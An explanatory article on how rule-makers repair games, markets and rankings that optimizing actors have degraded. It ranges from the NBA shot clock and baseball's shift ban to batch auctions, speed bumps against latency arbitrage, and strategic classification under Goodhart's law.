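# How rule-makers repair a system that many optimizing actors have made worse

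## How many optimizing actors can make a shared system worse

Sports leagues, stock exchanges and search engines all run on rules that someone can change. The people who play, trade or publish under those rules look for any advantage the rules allow, and this often benefits everyone. Sometimes it makes the game, the market or the search results worse for the people they are meant to serve, and the rule-makers may then change the rules. This happened in professional basketball in the United States in the early 1950s.

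On November 22, 1950, the Fort Wayne Pistons visited the Minneapolis Lakers, who had lost only one home game the previous season and whose centre, George Mikan, nobody knew how to stop. Thornley's *Minneapolis Lakers 19-18 Loss* describes how the Pistons' coach, Murray Mendenhall, had his players hold the ball for as long as three minutes at a time and wait for the Lakers to come away from their basket. The crowd of 7,021 booed and stamped. Fort Wayne won 19–18 in the lowest-scoring game in the history of the National Basketball Association (NBA). The winners' leading scorer had five points, according to Basketball Reference's *Fort Wayne Pistons at Minneapolis Lakers Box Score, November 22, 1950*.

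The league president complained that the teams had disregarded the fans, and the teams reportedly reached a "gentleman's agreement" not to do it again. No team stalled for a whole game after that, but stalling near the end of games went on for almost four more years. According to Dockterman's *How the Shot Clock Saved Basketball*, a team with a small lead held the ball, the other team could only foul, and the last minutes turned into a free-throw contest. When Syracuse beat New York 75–69 in a 1954 playoff game, 75 of the 144 points came from free throws.

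Danny Biasone, who owned the Syracuse team, proposed a shot clock. He reckoned that the two teams took about 120 shots combined in the games he enjoyed, and 48 minutes divided by 120 is 24 seconds. From the 1954–55 season, a team that had not shot within 24 seconds lost the ball. Teams averaged 93.1 points that season, 13.6 more than the year before. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the clock, because the league introduced a limit on team fouls at the same time and Mikan retired before the season began (Los Angeles Times, *1954-55 Season*).

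The same parts appear in markets and on the web, so they need general names. An *actor* is anyone who optimizes within the rules, such as a team, a trading firm, a website owner, or an AI agent (an AI system that acts for someone over several steps, for example by bargaining or buying). A *rule-maker* is the body that can change the rules. A *degraded equilibrium* is a stable pattern of play in which no actor gains by stopping alone, though the system serves its users worse than before. Late-game stalling was one, because a team that kept shooting while ahead risked giving its opponents the ball, and those opponents would still have stalled when they were ahead. A *repair* is a rule change meant to move the system out of a degraded equilibrium.

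A *workaround* is a new tactic that complies with the wording of a repair but defeats its purpose. Australian football may have produced one. In 2006 the league let defenders restart play sooner after a "behind", a one-point score, presumably to keep the game moving. Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, believe this led defenders to concede behinds on purpose more often to get the restart. Hawthorn did so eleven times when it won the 2008 final, and the league restricted the tactic in 2009. The league made 51 rule changes in the two decades after it set up a rules committee in 1994, up from 17 in the two decades before. Kendall and Lenten suspect that some of the 51 repaired the effects of earlier changes.

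### Two firms and a prize of 30

A small example shows why actors who can all see the damage still carry on. Two firms compete for a prize of 30, and each may spend 10 on speed. If both spend, or neither does, they split the prize. If only one spends, it takes everything. A firm's own result, after costs, looks like this:

| | Rival does not spend | Rival spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm does not spend | 15 | 0 |
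| Firm spends | 20 | 5 |

If its rival holds back, a firm gets 20 by spending and 15 by holding back. If the rival spends, the firm gets 5 by spending and nothing by holding back. Spending is the better choice either way, so both firms spend and get 5 each, when both could have had 15. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, presents the speed race between trading firms in the same two-by-two form.

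A promise to hold back would be fragile, since either firm could go from 15 to 20 by breaking it. A ban on the spending works because it leaves only the top left cell, where each firm gets 15. Splitting the prize equally regardless of speed also works, because a firm that spends 10 then gets 5 and a firm that doesn't gets 15, so neither spends. In theory, both rules give the same result, but the rule-maker has to see what the firms buy to enforce the ban, while the equal split only requires it to control how it hands out the prize.

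The example counts only the effects on the firms. If the 30 comes from customers, they pay it under either rule. To help them, a repair must also shrink the prize.

### Baseball, fast trading and web search

In baseball the tactic was the infield shift, which places three or more infielders on the side of second base where the batter usually hits. Teams used it 6,882 times in the 2013 season and almost 60,000 times in 2021, according to The Dispatch's *Manfredball and the MLB's Crisis of Confidence*. Defector's *Welcome To Nowhere* explains why batters never responded by hitting to the empty side, as many people had expected them to. Pitchers threw in ways that made batters hit into the shift, and balls hit the other way came off the bat more slowly. The defence also gained more on the crowded side than it lost on the empty one, especially against left-handed batters, so no team had a reason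 to give up the shift.

Theo Epstein, who had built championship teams in Boston and Chicago, said when he left the Chicago Cubs in 2020 that executives like him had "unwittingly had a negative impact on the aesthetic value and entertainment value" of baseball, the Daily Herald reported. He later became a consultant to the league and, according to Audacy's *Theo Epstein wants general managers to scale back on analytics*, wanted general managers to take their "team hat off" and think about the whole industry. He was asking for the same restraint that the two firms could not keep up. The league banned the shift from 2023.

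Stock exchanges mostly match each new order the instant it arrives. A market maker posts prices at which others can buy or sell at any moment, for example offering to buy a share at 10.00 and sell it at 10.02. The 0.02 gap, called the spread, is the market maker's income and a cost to ordinary investors. By the late 2000s fast, automated firms had taken over most of this work, and Aldridge's survey cites early evidence that algorithms narrowed spreads. But when news changes a share's value, the posted price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach it profits at the market maker's expense. So firms race to buy faster equipment, and investors end up paying for the race through the spread.

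The order in which a search engine ranks pages largely decides which ones people read. Google's original method, PageRank, dates from 1998 and judged a page's authority by the links to it from other pages, an approach modeled on academic citations, according to PPC Land. Links are a reasonable guide when people make them for reasons other than ranking. Once a high rank is worth money, website owners have a motive to produce links and pages just to improve their ranking. Pages made or placed to rank highly rather than to serve readers are called search spam. An owner who gives up spam alone may lose their place to a rival who doesn't. Google has written rules against search spam.

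AI agents are now joining shared systems. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that these agents may learn whatever a market's rules reward, so the rules can produce bad behaviour even when no single agent is at fault.

### Kinds of repair

The simplest repair is to ban the tactic. In February 1981 Australia's cricket captain told his bowler to roll the last ball of a match along the ground, so that New Zealand could not hit the six runs it needed to tie. The rules of that tournament allowed it. The sport's governing body then banned underarm bowling in that form of the game, as Kendall and Lenten recount. The shot clock is also a ban, with an automatic penalty. A ban works only if the rule-maker can define the tactic and an official can see it.

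Rule-makers can also leave the tactic legal and change the reward. In the two-firm example, spending is worthwhile only while it costs less than half the prize, so cutting the prize from 30 to anything below 20 would stop it. Leagues more often add a reward for the play they want. Super Rugby, for example, gives bonus points in the league table for such things as the margin of a win. Kendall and Lenten cite a study of the last eight minutes of its matches, which found that the bonus points changed how teams played in the way administrators had hoped.

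Exchanges can slow trading with a speed bump, a short delay on orders that is symmetric if it applies to all of them and asymmetric if it applies only to some. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. In the two-firm example, delaying both firms equally would change nothing, because the faster one would still arrive first. A delay helps if someone can use the extra time, as when a market maker withdraws an outdated price.

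The rule-maker can also change how it picks the winner. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose the frequent batch auction, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price. Arriving first within the interval then earns nothing, much as under the rule that splits the prize regardless of speed. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) presents the proposal as a model of a repair that targets one specific failure and keeps the core of the institution, but notes that the major exchanges have not adopted it.

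The last option is a discretionary penalty, where officials punish conduct that no written rule forbids. In May 1979 the English cricket team Somerset needed only to avoid a heavy defeat to reach a quarter-final. Its captain, Brian Rose, closed his side's innings after one over, with one run scored, and the match ended in 18 minutes, including a ten-minute break. He had checked beforehand with the governing board that this was legal. Eight days later the board's disciplinary committee voted 17 to 1 to expel Somerset from the competition. In the two-firm example, a firm would hold back once it expected a penalty of more than 5 for spending. Such a penalty is hard to evade because there is no written rule to work around. The drawback is that actors cannot know in advance what will count as an offence, even if they ask first, as Rose did.

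### Worse by whose measure

Whether a system has become worse depends on the standard used to judge it, and people who watch the same game can use different standards. After the 19–18 game, the Lakers' coach said he wanted no part of such basketball. Thornley reports that Dick Cullum, a Minneapolis columnist, thought it might have been the best game the professionals had played in the city, because the weaker team had found its best chance of winning. The article in The Dispatch defends the infield shift on similar grounds, as "superior gamesmanship", and adds that clever analysis lets teams with little money beat rich ones. A league that bans the shift to get more hits may lose some of these benefits.

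In trading, if spreads narrowed when algorithms arrived, investors may be better off than they were with human market makers, and the harm from the speed race is visible only in comparison with a hypothetical market without it. The choice of measure also affects which repair looks good. Aldridge points out that no trades take place between batch auctions, so prices reflect news later. Someone who cares mainly about spreads and someone who cares mainly about up-to-date prices could disagree about whether the same reform is an improvement.

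Rule-makers judge these problems with interests of their own. Kendall and Lenten note that sports administrators want to entertain, make money and develop the sport, while an athlete mostly wants to win. In some leagues the actors themselves vote on the rules. Ricou (2026), in *New rules, old habits*, recalls that English Premier League clubs voted three times in 2020 against allowing five substitutions a match, partly because they were concerned that the change would benefit clubs with deeper squads.

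Stock exchanges are best placed to stop the race among traders for speed, but they have a financial reason not to. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, estimate that the three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside the exchanges' own. That was several times what they earned from trading fees, which averaged a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade. In the paper's model, the exchanges all end up worse off if they all adopt a design that stops the race.

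Google's case is less clear. ADM+S Centre's *A US judge just called Google the 'highest quality search engine'* (2024) compares Google's results for the word "hotel" in different years. In 2013 the advertisements sat in a coloured box and a separate column. By 2024 they filled much of the screen before the main, unpaid results. But Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's rankings for over 18 years, has argued that people attempt fewer tasks when search results get worse, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. If he is right, neglecting quality would lead people to use Google less.

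### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical argument, such as the two-firm example, works out what follows from stated assumptions. It can show that a bad outcome doesn't require foolish or wicked actors, and it can identify the rules that would remove the incentive. But the outcome depends on the size of the numbers, which theory alone can't establish. If speed had cost 20 instead of 10, neither firm would have raced.

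A controlled trial applies a change to a randomly chosen group and compares it with everyone else, so that any difference between the two comes from the change or from chance. Liu (2025), in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*, describes a trial that Google ran on its own search results. For two and a half months, Google removed European press publications from the results of 1% of users in eight countries. The number of daily users fell by 0.8%, and revenue from search advertising did not change. Google had a stake in the result, since European law gives publishers a claim to payment, but the design is strong for measuring the effect of the removal on usage and revenue. It is weaker for measuring how actors respond, because 99% of users still saw the old results and publishers had little reason to change anything. Even trials this limited are rare in sport. Kendall and Lenten observe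 that leagues find it difficult to try out rule changes in practice, and that a trial would be unlikely to reveal every odd case.

Most evidence on repairs therefore comes from rules that a league or exchange simply introduced. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of such a rule by comparing the change in a group it affects with the change in an unaffected group. In the shot clock example, suppose teams in a second league without a clock had scored 5 points more in 1954–55 than the year before. The method would subtract that 5 from the NBA's 13.6-point increase and attribute the remaining 8.6 to the NBA's new rules. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 13.6 to them.

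The subtraction assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule change, as *The Effects of Major League Baseball's Ban on Infield Shifts* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2024) explains. Nobody can observe this directly, but a researcher can repeat the calculation for earlier years in which no rule changed, and the result should be near zero. Even then, the 8.6 would be the combined effect of the clock and the foul limit, since both reached the same teams at the same time.

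When a sport has only one top league, it is hard to find a good comparison group to study a rule change, but baseball had such a group for decades. In 1973 the American League let a "designated hitter" bat in the pitcher's place, while the otherwise similar National League did not. Economists compared the two leagues to test whether pitchers who never have to bat, and so need not fear revenge, hit more opponents with the ball. According to Kendall and Lenten, they do, though the comparison became less clean in 1997, when teams from the two leagues began to meet in the regular season.

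Plain measurement means only counting what happens in a running system. Ricou did this for fourteen top European football leagues, which raised their limit from three substitutions to five. Every league made more substitutions, but the share of the allowance used in 2025–26 ranged from 82.4% to 94.6% across leagues. The leagues ranked in almost the same order in their first season under the new limit as under the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. A single average over all the leagues would have hidden this pattern. The counts did not explain it. Ricou ran 51 tests of possible explanations, including money and the value of the players on the bench. Only one passed after a correction for the number of tests, and it largely restates how many substitutions a league makes.

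## Theory: why traders race for speed and which rules would stop it

The prize of 30 in the two-firm example had no stated source. On a stock exchange, the prize for speed is unintended. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) trace it to the exchanges' practice of handling orders one at a time, in the order they arrive.

The model has one share, a public signal of its value, some investors and a few fast trading firms. The signal could be the price of a futures contract in Chicago, from which everyone can infer at the same moment what a fund holding the same shares should be worth in New York. Investors arrive at random to buy or sell one share for reasons of their own. One of the trading firms acts as market maker. If the share is worth 10.00, this firm might offer to buy at 9.99 and sell at 10.01.

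Then the signal jumps, and the share is worth 10.10. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its offer to sell at 10.01. At the same moment, every other trading firm sends an order to buy at 10.01. If the withdrawal reaches the exchange first, no trade happens. If one of the orders gets there first, the market maker loses 9 cents to the firm that sent it. This kind of profit is called latency arbitrage, and the firms that chase it are called snipers.

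The market maker knows as much as the snipers do, but even if it is just as fast, it usually loses the race because its one message to withdraw its quote competes with messages from several snipers. With three equally fast firms, including the market maker, the withdrawal arrives first only a third of the time.

### What sets the spread

The spread has to cover these losses. The model's condition for it is

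*a* × *s*/2 = *b* × *L*

Here *s* is the spread, *a* is the average number of investors who arrive per minute, and *b* is the average number of jumps in the share's value per minute. *L* is the average gain per jump from hitting an outdated price. A sniper gains *J* − *s*/2 from a jump of size *J* if the jump is larger than half the spread, and otherwise doesn't trade and gains zero. The left side is what investors pay the market maker each minute, since each buys at half a spread above the share's value or sells at half a spread below it. The right side is the total gain per minute available to those who win the races to outdated prices.

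Suppose nine investors arrive per minute, and the value jumps by 10 cents once per minute. The condition becomes 9 × *s*/2 = 1 × (10 − *s*/2), so the spread is 2 cents. Both sides equal 9 cents per minute.

The right side counts the full 9 cents, even though the market maker sometimes escapes, because a market maker could always choose to be a sniper instead. With three firms, the market maker collects 9 cents from investors and loses 9 cents in two races out of three, keeping 3 cents per minute on average. Each sniper wins one race in three and also makes 3 cents. If the spread were wider, a sniper would rather undercut the market maker and take its place, and if it were narrower, the market maker would do better by sniping.

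Each firm's 3 cents is what it earns before paying for its equipment. In the 2015 model, firms keep entering the race and buying speed until their total costs equal the full 9 cents, leaving them no profit. The nine investors paid that 9 cents, so they finance the race.

### Faster equipment, same prize

The condition does not include speed. If every firm cuts its reaction time from ten milliseconds to one, the race ends sooner, but each firm still wins a third of the time and the prize is still 9 cents. A firm gains a lot by being faster than the others, but that gain disappears when they all speed up equally.

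Budish, Cramton and Shim checked this against prices from 2005 to 2011 for two products that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a minute but barely moved together over a millisecond, so one of them was often briefly out of date. The median opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, while the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The model predicts both the shorter opportunities and the unchanged profit. There were about 800 opportunities on an average day, and more when the market was volatile. By the paper's estimate, they were worth roughly $75 million a year, but that figure covers a single, unusually well-matched pair of products and is a poor guide to the total across the whole market.

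In other models, speed does change the spread, but the direction differs. In the model in Menkveld and Zoican (2014), *Need for Speed?*, a faster exchange leads the market maker to trade more often with snipers and less often with ordinary investors, so it widens the spread. They report supporting evidence from a speed upgrade at NASDAQ OMX. By contrast, Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, read most of the evidence as linking faster trading to narrower spreads. Both can be right, because speed helps snipers trade on a market maker's outdated prices but also helps the market maker update those prices first.

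### How a batch auction changes the contest

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a frequent batch auction, which sets a single price for all the orders in an interval and protects the market maker in two ways.

First, holding auctions at intervals makes a small speed advantage matter less often. Suppose the fastest sniper is a tenth of a millisecond quicker than the market maker. On a continuous exchange, that advantage decides every race. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, the market maker can withdraw its price in time whenever the news comes in the first 99.9 milliseconds of the interval. The sniper's advantage matters only if the news comes in the last tenth of a millisecond, or one thousandth of the time.

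The second is competition on price. Suppose the market maker fails to withdraw its offer to sell at 10.01 before the auction, and the share is now worth 10.10. On a continuous exchange, the first of several snipers to arrive would buy the share for 10.01. In the auction, their bids all count as arriving together, so the highest bidder gets the share and faster equipment gives no advantage. The snipers outbid one another until the price reaches 10.10, where there is no profit left. Since everyone trades at the auction's single price, the market maker receives 10.10 for the share it had offered at 10.01.

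In the worked example the spread would then fall to zero, because outdated prices were the market maker's only cost. A later version of the model, by Budish, Lee and Shim, adds informed traders, who know something about the share's value that others don't. Auctions don't protect a market maker from them, because the market maker doesn't know its price is wrong. Suppose one more 10-cent jump happens per minute, and only an informed trader sees it. The spread is then about 3.6 cents on a continuous exchange and 2 cents on a batch auction exchange, where it only covers losses to informed traders.

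Auctions protect outdated quotes through price competition only when at least two snipers are in the same auction. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020) models a market in which fast traders arrive at different times. If auctions are very frequent, a sniper is more likely to be alone in one and can then take the outdated price without outbidding anyone. Longer intervals and faster trading both put more snipers into each auction. In this model, speed therefore narrows the spread, contrary to the usual worry, although fast traders still make less from the news than they would in continuous trading.

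It is therefore unclear how long the interval should be. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested a tenth of a second, for example, while the 2024 paper uses intervals that are probably below a millisecond. Trading firms have objected to the whole idea. A representative of the FIA European Principal Traders Association, an industry group, told Markets Media that investors could not be sure what price they would get, and that market makers would have to wait for the next auction to hedge (offset the risk of one trade with another). The delay in hedging is a reasonable concern at a tenth of a second, but much less of one at a millisecond. The association also wanted the market, not a regulator, to choose how an exchange matches orders. That is a separate argument, and it depends on whether exchanges have any reason to choose well.

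### Delaying everyone, or only some

A symmetric speed bump delays all messages equally, so the faster one still arrives first. IEX's speed bump nevertheless helps certain orders, because the exchange updates their prices itself, without the delay. It does not help market makers that update their own prices, and Budish, Lee and Shim count IEX among the designs that address only part of latency arbitrage.

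Now suppose an exchange delays every message except withdrawals by 350 millionths of a second. If a sniper's order takes 50 millionths to reach the exchange and the market maker's withdrawal takes 60, the withdrawal takes effect first because the delay pushes the order's total to 400. The market maker escapes as long as it is slower than the sniper by less than the delay, so it doesn't need the fastest equipment. In practice exchanges often exempt other messages too, and Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, say that asymmetric bumps may slow only the orders that take a posted price.

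Baldauf and Mollner support the asymmetric kind, and their argument concerns research as well as spreads. In their model, the same share trades on several exchanges, and some investors pay for research into what it is worth. Suppose one of these investors finds that the share is underpriced and sends orders to buy it on three exchanges. The orders arrive at slightly different times, and when the first one goes through, fast traders guess that the buyer has information about the share's value. The market maker sends cancellations to the other two exchanges, while snipers try to buy at its old prices there before the cancellations or the investor's remaining orders arrive.

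The investor may end up with a third of the shares they wanted. If faster trading makes this happen often, research pays less, so people do less of it and prices reflect less information. But the market maker also loses less to informed investors, so it charges a narrower spread.

Baldauf and Mollner argue that snipers make this trade-off worse than it has to be. The spread is narrowest for a given amount of research when all the profit from a discovery goes to whoever made it, but snipers take a share without discovering anything. An asymmetric speed bump stops the snipers and leaves the market maker free to withdraw its quotes. In the published version of their model, *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (2020), Baldauf and Mollner find that either this delay or a batch auction brings the market back to the best available combinations of spread and information.

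They do not claim that every trader benefits. The market maker can still see one of the investor's orders go through and withdraw its quotes before the next one arrives, and the bump makes this easier by delaying the next order. They think this may be good, since such withdrawals are largely how fast trading has narrowed spreads. People who care more about well-researched prices could reasonably see it as the main problem with the design.

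Critics have also said that delaying only some orders is unfair, and have pointed out that fast market makers, who need little help, benefit first. Baldauf and Mollner reply that the delay depends on the type of order, not on who sends it, and that competition will make market makers pass on some or all of the gain through narrower spreads. The second reply holds only if there are enough market makers to compete. Baldauf and Mollner also prefer the bump to an auction because it is a smaller change, which exchanges and traders may find easier to accept.

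If snipers could never win, they would have no reason to buy speed. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), a laboratory experiment, found that asymmetric speed bumps cut investment in speed by only about 20% and symmetric ones did not cut it.

### A speed bump that sells more speed

Aoyagi (2021), in *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays*, finds that a speed bump can lead fast traders to buy more speed than before. The model has two fast traders and several exchanges. Each trader posts a price on one exchange and watches the exchanges for the other's price. When news comes, each tries to withdraw its own price and trade against its rival's. They can buy as much speed as they like, and each trader's chance of acting first equals its share of their combined speed, so a trader with speed 3 beats one with speed 1 three times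 out of four.

The delay in this model makes a sniper's order fail with some probability, which lowers the value of speed because a fast order is less likely to succeed. But market makers who feel safer post narrower spreads, which leaves a sniper more profit on each outdated price it hits. Traders also post more of their prices on the exchange with the delay. If there are two exchanges, the traders are equally fast, and the delay halves a sniper's chances on one exchange, each trader posts there two thirds of the time. A sniper then has more to gain from being fast on that exchange. Aoyagi finds that as the delay becomes more intense, demand for speed first rises and then falls.

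The sharpest difference between Aoyagi's model and Baldauf and Mollner's is that some snipers get past his speed bump. Baldauf and Mollner's delay stops all of them, so snipers have no reason to buy speed. Aoyagi himself puts more emphasis on how his traders behave, since they are few enough to know that their own speed affects the price their rival posts.

A leaky bump does not by itself produce his result, as the earlier example with nine investors shows. If the bump in that example stops half of the snipers' orders, the spread falls from 2 cents to about 1.05 cents, and each successful hit pays slightly more. But the total prize falls from 9 cents per minute to 4.7, so spending on speed would fall too.

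It also matters that the exchange acts alone. In an example using Aoyagi's formula for the traders' profits, four exchanges charge the same price for speed, two traders are equally fast, and there is one piece of news for every nine ordinary trades. If one exchange adopts a bump that halves the snipers' chances, demand for speed rises by about 28% on that exchange and falls by 36% on the other three, so total demand falls by about 20%. If all four adopt the same bump, the total falls by about half. At least under these simple conditions, an exchange that adopts the bump alone sells more speed at its rivals' expense, but a regulator who wants less total spending on speed has little reason to worry about Aoyagi's result.

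Aoyagi concludes that for-profit exchanges will introduce delays without any government telling them to. Budish, Lee and Shim come to nearly the opposite conclusion about designs that stop sniping completely.

### Whether exchanges would adopt the repair themselves

In their model, each exchange first chooses between continuous trading and batch auctions, then sets one price for trading and another for speed. Fast trading firms then decide where to buy speed, and finally everyone trades. Two features of American rules as they stood in 2024 matter a great deal: any exchange can trade any listed share, and traders can see the prices on all exchanges and send an order to the best one at almost no cost.

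If every exchange trades continuously, competition drives trading fees to zero, because an exchange that charged more would lose all its business. But each exchange is the only seller of speed on its own market, since a computer next to Nasdaq's doesn't help in a race at the New York Stock Exchange. Exchanges still can't take all the profit from these races, because fast firms can threaten to post their prices elsewhere. With three exchanges and six fast firms, the exchanges together get less than 30% of that profit.

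If one exchange switches to batch auctions, its market makers no longer need to cover losses from sniping, so they offer narrower spreads, and all the trade moves there. The exchange avoids the problem that often makes new platforms fail, where buyers won't come without sellers and sellers won't come without buyers, because the rules let every order go to whichever exchange has the better price. It can also charge a trading fee, as long as the fee is less than what investors save. But if a second exchange copies it, competition pushes trading fees back to zero, and neither exchange can make up the revenue by selling faster access.

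Take the prize of 9 cents per minute again, with six fast firms and three equal exchanges. An exchange's profits in cents per minute are:

| | No rival adopts auctions | A rival adopts auctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange keeps continuous trading | less than 0.9 | 0 |
| Exchange adopts auctions | more than 7.5 | 0 |

If the exchanges made this choice only once, each would adopt auctions, since that can bring in more and never brings in less. They would all end up with nothing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two trading firms. The trading firms avoided waste by holding back, but if the exchanges hold back, the waste continues and investors pay for it.

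Exchanges can decide repeatedly whether to adopt auctions, which makes it easier for them to keep holding off. An exchange that adopts auctions earns its 7.5 cents only until the others copy it, and gives up its 0.9 cents for good. In this example, adopting is certain to pay if the period before rivals copy accounts for at least 12% (0.9 divided by 7.5) of the present value of all future profits. At an interest rate of 5%, that period would have to last a little over two and a half years. If rivals can copy the design within months, the exchange has good reason not to adopt it.

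In 2014, the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said she was wary of prescribing a trading speed but receptive to "competitive solutions" such as batch auctions. That approach assumes somebody will profit from offering the solution. Budish, Lee and Shim agree that ordering all exchanges to adopt auctions would work, but they think a smaller "push" would be enough. The regulator could temporarily forbid other exchanges to copy the first adopter, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for certain drugs that nobody can patent. They roughly estimate that one or two years might be long enough, allowing for some frictions that their main model leaves out.

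The regulator could also make it cheaper to start an exchange. IEX is estimated to have raised over $100 million before the SEC approved it as an exchange in 2016. A newcomer has no speed revenue to lose, so it has more reason than an established exchange to try a new design.

A push is also safer than a mandate if the regulator is wrong about the design. If batch auctions did not narrow spreads, the first exchange to adopt them would attract little trading, and the others would have no reason to follow. This safeguard depends on brokers sending their clients' orders to the best price, and brokers may have other interests.

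The one American proposal that would have dealt fully with latency arbitrage fits this account, though a single case can't confirm it. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had a very small share of trading and earned little from selling speed, proposed an asymmetric speed bump. The larger exchanges opposed it. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

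Investors could in principle fund their own exchange, but Budish, Lee and Shim suspect that the speed race costs each of them too little for anyone to bother. They cite an estimate of about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Across the world's stock markets this comes to about $5 billion a year, and the trading firms and exchanges that share the money have a strong incentive to defend it.

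The exchanges in Aoyagi's model seem more willing to change, but they adopt a speed bump that leaves some sniping in place and lets them keep selling speed. Budish, Lee and Shim observe something similar among real exchanges, where, apart from the Chicago proposal, the new designs came from entrants or small exchanges and dealt with only part of the problem. If both papers are right, a regulator that waits for exchanges to act will mostly get partial repairs. The SEC took a step towards pushing exchanges to change in October 2019, when it invited proposals for trading shares that rarely change hands. It named batch auctions as one possibility and said it might let an exchange with a new design be the only one to trade the shares it lists.

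## Theory: why a repaired ranking or test gets gamed again

A batch auction can stop rewarding speed because an exchange doesn't need to know which trader is fastest. Schools and search companies have a harder problem because they must pick out able students or good pages using observable traits that applicants and website owners can often change.

The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could choose students by counting their parents' books. Parents would then stockpile unread books, and the count would stop predicting much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists such manipulation as one of at least four mechanisms behind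 the law. Another can occur without manipulation, because it requires only a measure that correlates imperfectly with the goal.

The harm depends on how far scores can rise above true quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that selecting more strictly by score can become useless or even harmful if very large gaps between score and quality are common enough. Suppose a search engine picks the top-scoring page out of a million. The top page must be close to the best if no score is far above the page's quality, but if a few pages have hugely inflated scores, one of them will probably come first.

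### Raising the pass mark

In the model by Hardt and colleagues, a rule-maker publishes a test, and each actor then decides whether to change the traits the test measures. Actors make the change only if passing is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes.

Suppose a school wants to admit every applicant with an ability of 50 or more, and its test would measure ability exactly if nobody gamed it. A place is worth 10 to each applicant, and each extra point on the test costs 2 in coaching that raises only the score. Applicants will pay for up to four extra points, which cost 8, but not five, which cost 10 and leave no gain. If the pass mark is 50, applicants with abilities from 46 to 49 will therefore pay for coaching and pass.

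The school's best response is to raise the pass mark to 54. An applicant with an ability of 50 can still reach it by paying 8 for coaching, while one with an ability of 49 would have to pay 10 and gives up. The school now admits exactly the people it wants, but those with abilities from 50 to 53 have to buy coaching they didn't need before. If there is one applicant at each level, the qualified applicants now spend 20 in total, the same amount the unqualified ones spent before the change, so the repair doesn't reduce the waste. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this extra spending by qualified people the "cost of strategy".

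A higher mark does more damage when gaming costs some people more than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) illustrates such unequal costs with the SAT, an American admissions test. Suppose a point costs some applicants 5, perhaps because they live far from a tutor. They will buy only one point, so with a pass mark of 54, those with abilities of 50, 51 and 52 fail even though they are qualified. A mark of 51 would be right for them, but it would let in applicants with cheap coaching whose ability is 47 or higher.

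The school could instead make admission partly random near the line. Suppose the chance of a place is zero at a score of 47 and rises by 20 percentage points with each point, reaching 100% at 52. An extra point is then worth 2 to an applicant, so nobody whose cost per point is 2 or more gains from coaching. But the school will make some wrong decisions, because an applicant at 49 gets in 40% of the time and one at 50 is rejected 40% of the time.

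A rule-maker can also test for things that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues show that, for a broad class of cost functions, no rule does better than a cut-off on the total cost of acquiring an applicant's features. Features that anyone can change freely then count for nothing. Such a test is hard to game, but it can still be poor if the features that are hard to acquire are weak evidence of ability. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had estimated its cost badly. They simulated the gaming with their own model, however, so the result doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

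Rule-makers often prefer to keep the test secret, but Hardt and colleagues object that information about it leaks and that outsiders can learn a lot from who passes. In web search, the rankings are publishers' only clue to the secret formula. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) report in *Competitive Search* that publishers imitate pages that ranked highly before, and that students did the same in small contests.

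### Ranking pages when publishers react

Search engines usually rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant, which gives readers the best first result as long as the pages stay the same. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) ask in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* whether this method is still best once publishers rewrite their pages to rank higher.

Suppose 70 of every 100 searches are about bicycle prices and 30 are about bicycle repairs. Two publishers have one page each, and readers use only the top result. If both write about prices, each comes first for 35 searches. A publisher who switched to repairs would get only 30, so neither switches, and people who search for repairs find nothing. If each page can cover only one topic, no other ranking rule would serve readers better.

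Suppose a page can also cover both topics, and that such a mixed page serves readers 90% as well as a page devoted to their topic. When someone searches for prices, relevance ranking always puts a page about prices above a mixed page. Ben Basat and colleagues propose putting the mixed page first some of the time, for example by tossing a coin. The table shows how many searches a publisher's page satisfies. Each search answered by a mixed page counts as 0.9.

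| | Rival writes about prices | Rival covers both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance ranking: publisher writes about prices | 35 | 70 |
| Relevance ranking: publisher covers both | 27 | 45 |
| Coin toss: publisher writes about prices | 35 | 35 |
| Coin toss: publisher covers both | 58.5 | 45 |

Under relevance ranking, both publishers do best to write about prices, and readers get 70 out of a possible 100. With the coin toss, both do best to cover the two topics, and readers get 90. A page only about repairs is never the best choice under either rule.

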